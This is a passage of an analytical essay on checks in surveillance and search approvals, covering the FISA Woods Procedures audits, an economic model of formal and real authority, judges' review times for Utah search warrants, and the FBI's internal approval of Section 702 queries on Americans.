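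Even perfect compliance with the Woods Procedures would leave two gaps. When a statement comes from an informant, the file must show that the informant said it, but the agent doesn't have to establish that it is true, so Steele's allegations could pass without any corroboration. The procedures also test only what the application contains, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General acknowledged in a March 2020 memorandum that they do not focus on completeness. The first Page application contained seven errors. Careful use of the procedures should have caught the two misstatements, because a document in the file contradicted one and the handling agent would have rejected the other. It would probably have missed most of the five omissions. For example, the required search for the target's past relationships covered the FBI, but Page's relationship was with another agency.

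### The audits of 2020 and 2021

To find out whether the Page case was an exception, the Inspector General selected 29 applications to surveil or search US persons that the court had approved between October 2014 and September 2019. The auditors visited eight FBI field offices and compared each application with its Woods File. For four of the applications, the FBI could not find the original file, and for three of those it didn't know whether one had ever existed. The other 25 all had apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 per application on average and about 65 in the worst. In March 2020, the Inspector General wrote to the FBI's director that "we do not have confidence" that the FBI had followed its own procedures (UPI, 2020).

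The FBI and the Justice Department then reviewed the 29 applications themselves. According to the final audit of September 2021, the department reported to the court 209 errors in 27 of the applications. In another 209 instances, the Woods File lacked adequate support for a statement, but the FBI later found support elsewhere. The FBI also checked its files for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020 and found that at least 183 were missing or incomplete. That is under 3%, compared with four of 29 in the auditors' sample. But the auditors chose their sample by judgment rather than at random, so its error rates can't be projected onto all applications.

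The department considered four of the 209 errors material, meaning capable of influencing the court's finding of probable cause, and concluded that none had undermined the finding in any of the 29 cases. The FBI pointed out that the first 14 applications it reviewed contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which it flagged 64, or 2.4%, and judged one material. Many of the 205 errors that the department called immaterial were trivial, including 42 wrong dates and 38 typographical errors, but 93 were statements that deviated from their source and 17 were statements for which nobody could find any support. In one of the material errors, an application said that the target supported a certain organization but left out that he or she had made the remarks in question to provoke law enforcement officers.

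The department's reply has some merit, since a wrong date rarely makes a sound wiretap unlawful. One field office complained that the push for "picture perfect" binders was taking effort away from making sure the facts that matter were accurate. The Page case partly supports that complaint, because most of the omissions would have remained even with a perfect binder.

The count of four is open to doubt for two reasons. First, the people who judged materiality belonged to the organizations that had made the errors. In 30 instances, FBI field staff told the auditors that a suspected inaccuracy was not an error, but the department's lawyers later decided that it was. One of the 30, which a field office had dismissed as "subjective", turned out to be a material omission. The auditors also examined earlier internal reviews, which had found about 390 problems and classed none as material.

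The second reason is that the auditors compared the applications with the Woods Files and did not search the underlying case files for facts that undermined the applications. Their method would have missed most of what went wrong in the Page case. The FBI looked further in its follow-up and found some omissions, but it too started from the statements in the applications.

emptywheel's *It Turns Out Carter Page Was Not Special* (2020) drew the opposite conclusion from the March memorandum, but the same limitation applies. The Page applications contained between 8 and 16 claims without support in the Woods File. The final figures for the sample of 29 average about 14 errors or unsupported statements per application. In their paperwork, then, the Page applications were ordinary. But the damage in the Page case came mainly from omitted evidence, and the audit doesn't measure how often other applications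 leave out such evidence.

The audit found that supervisors, who had to confirm that the Woods File supported every statement, usually left only a signature as a record of their review. The auditors therefore could not tell whether anyone had checked the documents, but supervisors had signed off on files with hundreds of defects. Some agents kept one file for an original application and all its renewals, and threw out documents the latest version no longer needed, which made the earlier versions hard to check.

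The government's own inspections had a different flaw, which was that field offices knew in advance which applications would be inspected. An office with notice can tidy up a file, which makes the file weak evidence of what the supervisor had when signing. In *Cross Filings NSD Figures Out How Woods Procedures Are Supposed to Work* (2020), emptywheel objected that such inspections test only the accuracy of the paperwork, and proposed that inspectors first collect the files without notice and then visit the office to ask about anything missing.

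### The court's orders and the new rules

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, described "troubling instances" in which FBI staff gave the department's lawyers information that the FBI's own records contradicted or did not support, and withheld facts that weakened the case against Page. On 17 December 2019, eight days after receiving the Inspector General's report, the court ordered the government to explain how it would make its applications accurate and complete. The court also appointed an outside adviser, who found the FBI's first plan insufficient and proposed further measures, several of which the government accepted. In April 2020, after the memorandum on the Woods Files, the court ordered the government to assess whether the 29 applications contained material errors and whether those errors had invalidated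 any of the court's orders.

The judges were again relying on the government's own account. The department first reported two material errors, then two more in an October 2020 letter that also answered the court's questions about the department's earlier findings. In November, the FBI told the court that it had "accounted for" all of its roughly 7,146 Woods Files, but it did not say how many its staff had just reassembled. The Inspector General counted at least 179 such cases in the FBI's records, in addition to the four from his sample, and concluded that the court had not received precise enough information to assess the problem.

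Most of the new rules took effect in July 2021. Field agents who know the case now swear to the application, and they must identify each factual statement that needs a supporting document. Supervisors must check every statement, including repeated ones, and must attest that the department's lawyers have received all information that could reasonably cast doubt on the application. This last duty addresses the failure in the Page case, but the FBI must still recognize such information. Lawyers at headquarters, rather than the field offices, now choose which applications the field offices' lawyers will review. The Justice Department also dropped its plan to announce in advance which applications its inspectors would examine.

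In May 2020 the department began a different kind of inspection, the completeness review, which looks for material facts that an application omitted. Its lawyers did eight of these reviews, covering 42 applications, between August 2020 and February 2021. Among these reforms, the reviews come closest to testing for what went wrong in the Page applications, but the reviewers belong to the division that files the applications.

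It is hard to say how much difference the changes have made. All 29 applications in the audit predate them. The FBI's general counsel wrote in September 2021 that repeated messages from the leadership had significantly improved compliance with the Woods Procedures, but the letter gave no error rate before or after. Officials called the completeness reviews useful, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much the reviews helped.

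### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how someone can have the power to refuse and still not control the decision. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority." In their model, a subordinate makes a recommendation, and a boss has the final say over which of several projects to carry out, if any. The boss corresponds to the approver and the subordinate to the requester.

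At first neither of them knows what the projects are worth. By making an effort to find out, the approver becomes fully informed with probability *E* and the requester with probability *e*. An informed approver picks the project she likes best. If only the requester is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The requester therefore has real authority with probability

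(1 − *E*)*e*

If *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, the requester in effect decides 81% of the time and the approver 10%, even though the approver always has the right to refuse. In the remaining 9%, no project goes ahead.

Deferring in this way can be sensible. Let *B* be the approver's gain from her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the requester's favourite. The closer α is to 1, the better their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected gain is

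*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

With α at 0.8 and the same values of *E* and *e*, this comes to about 0.75*B*. If she refused everything she had not checked herself, she would get only 0.1*B*.

The result depends on blind approval being better, on average, than no project at all. Aghion and Tirole secure this by assuming that the requester's favourite never harms the approver, an assumption that doesn't suit a court, since an unjustified wiretap is worse than none. A simple extension, which is not in their paper, shows the condition. Suppose that a sound request is worth *V* if approved, that a bad one does harm *H*, and that *p* is again the share of bad requests. Approving everything unchecked beats refusing everything unchecked if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pH*, or

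*p* < *V* / (*V* + *H*)

If a wrongful approval does nine times as much harm as a sound approval does good, approving every request unchecked makes sense only if fewer than one in ten is bad.

An approver who trusts the requester more also has less reason to investigate. In the model, the benefit of a little more checking is proportional to 1 − α*e*. With *e* at 0.9, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts this from 0.55 to 0.19, about a third as much. The Woods Procedures were supposed to give the court confidence in the FBI's facts. To the extent that they succeeded, they also gave the judges less reason to check those facts, which is dangerous only if agents don't follow the procedures.

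Scrutiny has a drawback in this model, because a requester who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checks improve behaviour. Honesty about the facts in a warrant application seems to belong with the tax cases, so checking those facts more closely should make agents more careful. But a court that second-guessed the FBI's choice of targets might well discourage some useful investigations.

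The model also predicts that a requester will volunteer information that makes the approver's checking easier only if β is greater than *e*, where β is the share of his own best outcome that he can expect if the approver chooses. A requester with *e* at 0.9 will therefore share the information only if he expects to get more than 90% of what he wants from an informed approver. The best-informed requesters, whose information the approver most needs, have the least reason to share it. This fits the Page case, but the Inspector General found no proof that the case agents withheld facts on purpose. Agents sincerely convinced of Page's guilt could have left out the same facts because they considered them unimportant.

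If the requester's interests differ too much from hers for blind approval, an approver who cannot investigate can still refuse until she sees proof. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe an approver who would be harmed by one of the possible projects and who approves only after the requester discloses information that rules it out. The information must be "hard", meaning that she can easily verify it once she has it. The case agent's assurance that Page's relationship with the other agency was "outside scope" did not qualify, but the FBI had held hard information since August 2016, two months before the first application, in the form of the agency's own account of the relationship.

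## Search warrants in Utah: how long judges spend on a request

The judges who approved the Carter Page applications had apparently read them, and went wrong because the FBI had left facts out. Ordinary police search warrants raise the more basic question of whether the judge reads the application at all. Courts almost never record how long judges spend reading, but Utah's electronic warrant system records to the second when a judge opens and decides each request. de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used these records to study 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took three minutes and three seconds.

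### The system and its records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a search warrant to be based on probable cause and to specify the place the police may search and what they may seize. The officer makes the case in a sworn statement called an affidavit, and the judge decides without hearing from the person whose home or phone the police want to search. In Utah, the officer picks a template and fills in the place, the items, the facts and a summary of the officer's own training and experience, known as the "hero statement". The system then alerts the judge on call. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*, James Blanch, a judge in the district that includes Salt Lake City, says he changes his ringtone to something like an air-raid siren for his week on duty. He approves a warrant by clicking a green thumbs-up.

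The timestamps came from the state's Department of Public Safety, which at first refused to release them. The affidavits came from the state courts' database, which forbids automated copying, so de Figueiredo and colleagues downloaded the files one by one and matched them to the timestamps by warrant number. For refused and withdrawn requests, they had the times but could not get the affidavit or the judge's name. They inferred the name from who was approving other warrants during the same shift, except in two of the eight judicial districts, where the shifts were too irregular.

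| Decision | Requests | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean | Mean without 17 extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 14:23 | 6:47 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 108:48 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 64:29 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 22:45 | 9:03 |

(Times are in minutes and seconds.)

Excluding requests that officers withdrew, judges approved over 93% of requests as first submitted and 98% in final form. Including withdrawals lowers these rates to 89.9% and 97.0%. The study treats withdrawals as happening before the judge could review the request, but it also lists review times for them, which suggests that judges had opened many of the withdrawn requests. The higher rates may therefore leave out some cases in which a judge caught a problem.

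About 70% of the requests that judges first rejected were approved after resubmission. Officers submitted one warrant seventeen times. As with the FISC's proposed applications, a refusal does the requester little harm, so officers have little reason to hold back a doubtful request. Officers had presumably fixed some of the requests before resubmitting them. Others may just have reached a more lenient judge, since several officers told the researchers that they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge's shift. Without the refused versions, nobody can tell how many fall into each group.

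Refusals took more than twice as long as approvals. In principle they should be quicker, because a judge can refuse a request at the first missing element but must check every element before approving it. de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges open a request expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. That is plausible, but judges must also give the officer a reason for a refusal, and the measured time includes doing so.

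### Reading speed

The median approved affidavit had 979 words. Adults read nonfiction silently at about 238 words a minute, so an ordinary reader would need just over four minutes. Because lawyers read legal texts faster, the researchers tested speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute. Judges gave a substantial share of approvals too quickly to have read every word, even at 650 words a minute. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed, or did not read in full, at least half of the affidavits they approved.

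Judges who saw early versions of these results offered several innocent explanations, and the researchers tested them:

- Drink-driving warrants, which let police take a blood sample, are nearly identical to one another and urgent, because the alcohol is disappearing. Judges approved them in a median of 1:58. Without them, the median for approvals rises by only 21 seconds, to 3:11.
- A judge who has already refused a request need only check the correction. Leaving out resubmissions raises the overall median by two seconds.
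- Officers investigating a group may file almost the same affidavit for each suspect. The researchers compared the wording of every pair of affidavits and dropped any that closely matched another. The median for approvals fell to 2:38.
- Much of an affidavit is standard text. The researchers first subtracted the 188 words of the general form, then used a language model to pick out only the facts of the case. The facts came to a median of 465 words.

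The first three checks support the study's conclusion, but the fourth weakens it more than the authors acknowledge. At an ordinary pace of 238 words a minute, a judge could read the 465 words of facts in a typical case in just under two minutes. The median approval took 2:50, so a judge who skipped the form and the hero statement would have had nearly a minute left to think. The spare time would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the software tended to miss some of the facts and a judge should also read the list of things to be searched. The typical approval time is therefore compatible with quick but real reading.

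The fastest approvals are much harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 requests within a minute, not counting drink-driving cases and resubmissions. These affidavits were about as long as the rest and only slightly more likely to be close copies of other affidavits. The median review took 43 seconds and the median statement of facts had 438 words, so a judge would have had to read about 610 words a minute to finish the facts alone. That is slow enough to scan a page for a particular word but too fast to weigh evidence.

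Judges spent more time on longer affidavits, although they probably skimmed the additional text. When the researchers controlled for the type of case, the judge and the time of day, 600 extra words went with about one extra minute. For motor-vehicle offences the median affidavit had 659 words and the median approval took 1:58. For violent crimes the figures were 1,190 words and 3:17, and for vice cases 1,416 words and 3:49. The researchers nevertheless argued that judges spent hardly any longer on long affidavits than on short ones, because the correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, De Figueiredo said this "suggests they are only doing a perfunctory reading". But extreme values can easily distort a correlation of this kind, and the data still included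 an approval that took 43 hours, during which the judge was surely doing other things.

### Differences between judges

Judges in the same district should receive a similar mix of requests over time, but in the Third District, which includes Salt Lake City, the slowest judges typically took nine or ten times as long to approve a request as the fastest. Statewide, twenty judges had a median approval time of two minutes or less, including a few with a median of around one minute.

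Approval rates also differed within districts, with some judges approving nearly every request and others fewer than 80%. De Figueiredo and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges as a group are not rubber stamps, since judges who read nothing would have no basis for refusing different numbers. It is also evidence that some judges make the wrong decisions. If the requests are alike, either the strict judges are refusing good ones or the lenient judges are approving bad ones. If officers save their weaker requests for lenient judges, those judges should be refusing more than their colleagues.

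Speed is still an imperfect measure of scrutiny. The researchers were surprised to find that, after controlling for other factors, judges who had been criminal defence lawyers decided over two minutes faster than the others. One of their explanations is that defence lawyers have learned where bad warrants usually go wrong. If so, these judges may be catching more problems in less time. The researchers caution that they can't establish the cause of the difference from figures like these.

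### Flawed warrants

The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants. As they expected, most were sound, but several had little or no basis for part of what they allowed. In one case, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and got a warrant for DNA samples from both people in the car without explaining in the affidavit what the DNA was for. In another, from 2013, an officer had traced child pornography to an internet subscriber and got permission, based on his experience with such cases, to search everyone living at the address.

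They then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One affidavit gave nearly 2,700 words of dense facts to support a night-time "no-knock" search, in which police enter unannounced. The judge approved it in 46 seconds. Reading it all in that time would take a speed of about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a search for a "rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly, and the warrant named no owner or address. Taken literally, it let police seize any phone that fitted the description. The mistake was probably harmless, but anyone who read the warrant would have noticed it.

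These examples show that judges approve some bad requests, but the researchers didn't count how many, so the examples can't show what share judges catch. The researchers also didn't read a matching set of slow approvals, which might have contained just as many errors.

### Twelve minutes or three

KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) includes a statement from the Utah judiciary, which said that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the study's data almost a year before publication and that the researchers chose not to make the corrections it suggested. According to the judiciary's own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The article called the study's three-minute figure an average too, which made the two figures look contradictory.

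The three-minute median is compatible with the judiciary's figure of 12 minutes, because a few long reviews can raise the mean well above the median. Suppose a judge decides nine requests in three minutes each and leaves a tenth open for 93 minutes while dealing with something else. The median is three minutes and the mean is 12. In the Utah data, the longest review lasted about four months, and 17 very long reviews, out of more than 33,000, raise the mean from 9 minutes 3 seconds to 22 minutes 45 seconds. The judiciary's figure falls between those two means.

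Earlier state data showed the same pattern. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that in the year from April 2017, the mean review took about eight minutes, yet judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in less than three. The remaining 40% must therefore have averaged more than 15 minutes. The mean is a fair guide to how long requests stay open on judges' screens, but the median better describes a typical request.

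The alleged inaccuracies remain in dispute. The statement quoted by KSL NewsRadio neither identifies them nor gives a median. Errors in the longest times would hardly affect the study's conclusions, but errors that made reviews look too short would. Some judges had told the researchers that the software sometimes logged them out mid-review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded time would be too short. The researchers found no sign of this, but they admit that their version of the data would probably not have shown it. The fault would have to be very common to raise the median much. Three-quarters of the recorded reviews took less than six minutes, so the true median could be six minutes only if at least a quarter of all the recorded times were too short.

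Older evidence that doesn't depend on Utah's software also makes a short median believable. Richard Van Duizend and colleagues studied warrants in seven American cities in 1980, when officers brought their papers to the judge in person. Their 1985 book, *The Search Warrant Process*, reports a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds for the 84 proceedings they observed. The sample is small, and unlike a judge reading a form, these judges could question the officer on the spot. But judges were deciding just as fast decades before Utah's system existed, even with a researcher watching, so electronic filing can't be the main reason for the speed.

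### Whether a low standard makes three minutes enough

Blanch described probable cause as "a relatively low standard". It requires enough evidence for a reasonable person to think that a crime was likely committed and that the search will turn up evidence of it. When researchers asked 166 judges in 1982 to express it as a degree of certainty, the average answer was about 45%, though answers ranged from 10% to 90%. Defenders of the system argue that police can easily meet this standard, that officers write their affidavits to be approved quickly, and that an experienced judge soon sees whether the necessary facts are there.

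But even under a low standard, the judge must find cause for every place and item in the request. An officer with good reason to look for a large stolen television, for instance, is not allowed to search small drawers. An officer can make a convincing case against the suspect in the first paragraph of an affidavit and ask for the entire contents of a phone in the last. de Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that some judges stop reading once they are convinced and then approve the whole request. That would fit the flawed warrants they found, several of which had some justification but allowed too much.

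The authors concede that nobody knows how long a proper review should take. Máximo Langer, a law professor who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, accepts this limitation but still finds the authors' concerns persuasive. Three minutes is probably enough for a drink-driving form but too little for a long affidavit about someone's digital life. Review times also vary so much among judges in the same district that it is hard to believe they are all spending the right amount of time.

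### Why later courts seldom correct a mistake

Utah's state court administrator told The Salt Lake Tribune that the system already has a check, because a defendant can challenge the warrant in court. Such challenges are rare. Blanch had seen two in six years. A 1983 study of 7,500 criminal cases in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania found that defendants tried to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. These low numbers could mean that most searches were lawful, but there are other reasons to expect few successes.

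One is the good-faith exception, which the US Supreme Court created in *United States v. Leon* in 1984. Even when a defendant proves that a warrant was invalid, the prosecution may use the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith. A careless approval therefore lets a bad search go ahead and also helps protect the results from challenge. The exception came too late to explain the 1983 figures, but it has presumably made successful challenges rarer since. Steve Burton, the president of Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, added that judges don't like to rule that a colleague was wrong, so lawyers often decide that a challenge isn't worth the trouble.

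Burton was more worried about people whose homes the police search without finding anything. These people are never charged, so no trial judge looks at the warrant. When police get records from a phone company or an e-mail provider, the person may never learn of the search. The judges who approved these warrants don't usually hear what the police found, so they can't learn from their mistakes.

Some judges have treated the later trial as a reason to review warrant requests less carefully. In a Virginia survey from the 1970s, they reasoned that a magistrate should generally issue the warrant because the police know the facts best and the case will be tried on its merits anyway.

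## FBI searches of Americans' communications: approval inside the requesting agency

A police officer in Utah must persuade someone outside the police, but an FBI agent who wants to search certain intercepted messages for an American's name needs only a colleague's approval, usually that of an FBI lawyer. The messages come from surveillance under Section 702 of FISA, which lets intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect the American's side of the exchange too. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its full national security investigations. It needs no warrant to search this data for information about Americans.

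Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The House had voted in April to extend it to 2029, but the Senate refused to take up the bill, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* recounts. Democrats then opposed any extension because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Collection continues because the certifications the FISC approved in March 2026 run until 17 March 2027. In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to act by 9 December, and some senators hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Congress had not renewed the law by 4 December, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that month that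 negotiators were still working on the defence bill and that some lawmakers feared it would fail.

### The approval rules

A search for an American must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, and the agent needs a specific factual basis for expecting that. For years, many searches failed this test. The FISC counted more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion, according to Locke Step's newsletter article *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, which favours a warrant requirement. Agents had searched for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Senior FBI officials blamed "confusion among the workforce" about the standard, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*.

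In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its search systems to prevent accidental searches and began to require advance approval for sensitive ones, such as searches for public officials. In April 2024 Congress wrote a fuller set of rules into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). A search now goes through these steps:

1. The agent, who must pass annual training, chooses to include Section 702 data. Previously the FBI's systems could include it by default.
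2. The agent writes a justification for the search.
3. An FBI attorney or supervisor approves it. Sensitive searches need approval from more senior officials. Only an attorney can approve a "batch job", which runs many searches under one justification.
4. Justice Department lawyers audit the search within 180 days.

RISAA also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or to meet a legal duty to preserve or hand over evidence. An agent involved in a violation immediately loses access to the raw data while the FBI reviews the case.

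The law lets a supervisor approve most searches, but the FBI at first allowed only attorneys to do so. Compliance improved afterwards, according to a 2025 review by the Justice Department's Inspector General (DOJ OIG). The FBI then considered letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve some searches, but told the Inspector General that it had shelved the idea for now. An attorney is probably the better choice, since a supervisor has more at stake in the agent's case.

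Even so, a lawyer who works for the requesting agency may share its mistakes. EPIC (2022) described an earlier Inspector General's report, which found that the FBI's lawyers and the Justice Department's national security lawyers disagreed about what the search standard meant. A senior department official thought the FBI read it much too broadly. If he was right, an FBI attorney who read each request carefully but applied the FBI's interpretation would have approved searches that the department considered unlawful.

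### What the FBI counts

| Reporting year (December to November) | FBI searches for Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

These official figures count unique search terms. An e-mail address counts once a year even if ten agents search for it, and a person with several addresses and phone numbers can be counted several times. "Americans" here means US persons, a legal category that includes permanent residents and many US companies. If a batch job contains 50 terms and only one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50.

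In 2025 the FBI ran 3,486 searches in batch jobs. An attorney could approve a whole batch with one decision, so there were fewer approvals than searches.

The counting method also explains part of the best-known decline. The FBI first reported 3.4 million searches in the year to November 2021 and about 204,000 in the following year. It later removed duplicates from the second figure, which appears to have cut it by about 40%, to 119,383, without any change in what agents did. Comparing the 3.4 million with the latest figures therefore mixes two counting methods.

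### Why the number fell

Approval can't explain most of the first decline, from 3.4 million to 204,000, because the FBI did not yet require it for every search. The change in defaults is a more likely cause. Agents who looked up a name in the FBI's systems had often searched Section 702 data without specifically intending to, and those searches stopped once agents had to choose to include that data. A few very large investigations may also have inflated the earlier total.

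Approval seems a likelier cause of the 90% drop in 2024, when RISAA extended the requirement to all searches for Americans, but the dates don't quite fit. The reporting year began on 1 December 2023, and the president signed RISAA on 20 April 2024. At the previous year's pace, agents would have used about 22,000 terms by then, four times the total for the whole reporting year. Unless a few big batch jobs inflated the 2023 figure, the rate must have fallen by at least three-quarters before the law took effect. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that wants a warrant requirement, says most of the procedures in RISAA were already in place. In 2023 the FBI had also introduced its penalties for improper searches.

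Lower demand for such searches is unlikely to explain the FBI's decline. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used or approved 3,755 search terms for Americans in 2023 and 7,845 in 2024. The comparison is rough because their work differs from the FBI's, but their total doubled in the year that the FBI's fell by nine-tenths. The work can't simply have moved to these agencies either, because their total rose by only about 4,000 terms while the FBI's fell by more than 50,000.

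If refusals had caused the drop, FBI attorneys would have had to turn down about nine requests in ten. ODNI instead attributes the low numbers to technical and policy controls and to "individual caution" among staff. Its table of FBI searches does not list refused requests, so the refusal rate is unknown. But the evidence fits the idea that a rule can sharply reduce requests even when the approver refuses few of them.

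An agent may drop a search because an attorney would refuse it, because writing the justification is tedious, or because the agent could lose access to the data after a later audit. The counts don't show which reason mattered most, so it is hard to tell how much of the caution came from the approver. They also don't show whether the dropped searches would have been useful.

The only official explanation for the 34% increase in 2025 is normal fluctuation. ODNI called the increase slight. The FBI had reported the figures to Congress in a letter of 11 March, which, according to The Record, gave no reason for the increase.

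Some of the concern about 2025 involves sensitive searches, but ODNI's table does not list them separately, so it can't show whether they rose. It does show that crime-only searches made to meet a duty to preserve or disclose evidence rose from 113 to 1,081. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect (2026) that either the FBI had become much more careful about defendants' rights or it was misusing these searches, and that she suspected misuse. ODNI attributes the rise to the number and type of court cases, which vary from year to year. Agents looked at results from only 245 of the searches, which is some evidence against large-scale fishing, though some of the other searches may have found nothing. Still, RISAA left few other ways to search for evidence of a crime, so an agent with a weak reason for a search has an incentive to classify it this way.

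### Searches that nobody logged

The counts omit an unknown number of searches. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) said that the FBI had used one search method without getting attorney approval or recording the factual basis for searches aimed at Americans. The government did not track or audit these searches. The Brennan Center says a FISC opinion of March 2025 revealed the violations. Some of the 2024 decline may therefore reflect a shift from searches that needed approval to searches that, in practice, did not, but nobody can measure how much without a log of those searches.

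A similar problem came up in March 2026, when the FISC approved the certifications but objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, justifications or records, according to a WIRED report reposted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The dispute is about whether narrowing a broad search's results to one American's messages counts as a new search. If it doesn't, an agent can read the same messages without asking for approval. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* says the ruling concerned the CIA and NSA as well as the FBI.

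The government had a 180-day deadline of 13 September to publish the ruling but had not done so by late October. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how often analysts used the filters or how many of those uses would have failed the search standard.

### The 98.9% compliance rate

The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9% and says that the FBI's internal auditors and the Justice Department's National Security Division review every search for an American. The FBI is part of the department, and the division also represents the government before the FISC. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, claimed a rate of over 99% and attributed that figure to the court, but the court relies heavily on the department to report violations.

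A double review of every search is a serious check, and far more than most authorization regimes have. If the rate of violations it found applies to all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 80 of them broke the rules. But the review covers only searches the FBI identified, so it can't include the unlogged ones.

The compliance rate also doesn't measure how well the attorneys screen requests, because it can be the same whether they catch most of the bad requests or none. Suppose agents submit 1,000 requests and 98.9% of those approved are compliant. If the attorneys refused none, they approved 11 bad requests and caught none. If they correctly refused 100, about 10 of the 900 they approved were bad, so they caught 91% of the bad requests.

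Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reported that the Inspector General's review covered one year and that he could not conclude the problems were "entirely in the past".

### A colleague or a judge

The government argues that the FBI needs no warrant because the agencies have already collected the messages lawfully and a search adds nothing to the collection. It also says that some useful searches involve people nobody suspects. An agent may be looking for the American victims of a foreign hacking operation, or checking that a traveller is not a terrorist with a similar name. In 2025, 786 search terms served mainly to protect the person concerned. A judge who required probable cause would have to refuse many such searches unless Congress made an exception.

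Officials also say that Section 702 supplies information for more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing. That is an argument for collecting foreigners' messages, which could continue even if the FBI needed a warrant to search Americans' messages.

In November 2026 Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups that opposed renewal through the defence bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes their argument that constitutional protections "should not depend on who is president". That dependence is the most serious weakness of internal approval. An FBI attorney may be able to refuse a careless agent, but both work for the same director. When the director is pressing for a search, a refusal could end the attorney's career, whereas a federal judge has life tenure.

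Courts have given the critics some support. According to Locke Step, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching the data is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for one US resident's messages had violated the amendment, but she allowed the evidence.

Locke Step also answers the objection that judges approved the flawed Carter Page applications. It argues that investigators could count the errors in those applications because the FBI had sworn to a detailed text, whereas a search for an American's communications leaves only a log entry. This understates the current rules, which require a written justification, but the agent doesn't swear to it before a judge. An oath might make agents more careful, though it didn't prevent the omissions in the Page applications.

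A warrant requirement would probably have its largest effect on what agents ask for. More than half of the search terms in 2025 (3,934) concerned targets or subjects of FBI investigations. The FBI can investigate someone without probable cause, so many of those searches might not qualify for a warrant. If agents still submitted most of them, judges would have less time for each request, since the court now handles only a few hundred surveillance and search applications a year. One application could cover several terms for the same person, but the caseload would still be much larger.

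The House bill of April 2026 would have kept approval inside the FBI but allowed only attorneys to give it. It would also have required monthly ODNI reviews of all searches for Americans and made knowing violations of the search rules a crime. These changes would strengthen the checks on searches that the FBI logs. But agents could still use a filter to reach the same messages, under this bill or a warrant requirement, unless the law also treated filtering as a search.

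## Review bodies in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Canada

In the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Canada, intelligence agencies need approval from an independent outside reviewer to use many of their powers, usually after a minister has agreed. The FBI, by contrast, approves its own agents' searches. In the latest annual figures, the Dutch reviewers turned down 4.5% of requests and the British ones about 0.2%, while Canada's turned down part of one authorization out of 14. The figures count different things, so they can't be used to rank the three countries by strictness.

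### The Dutch review board

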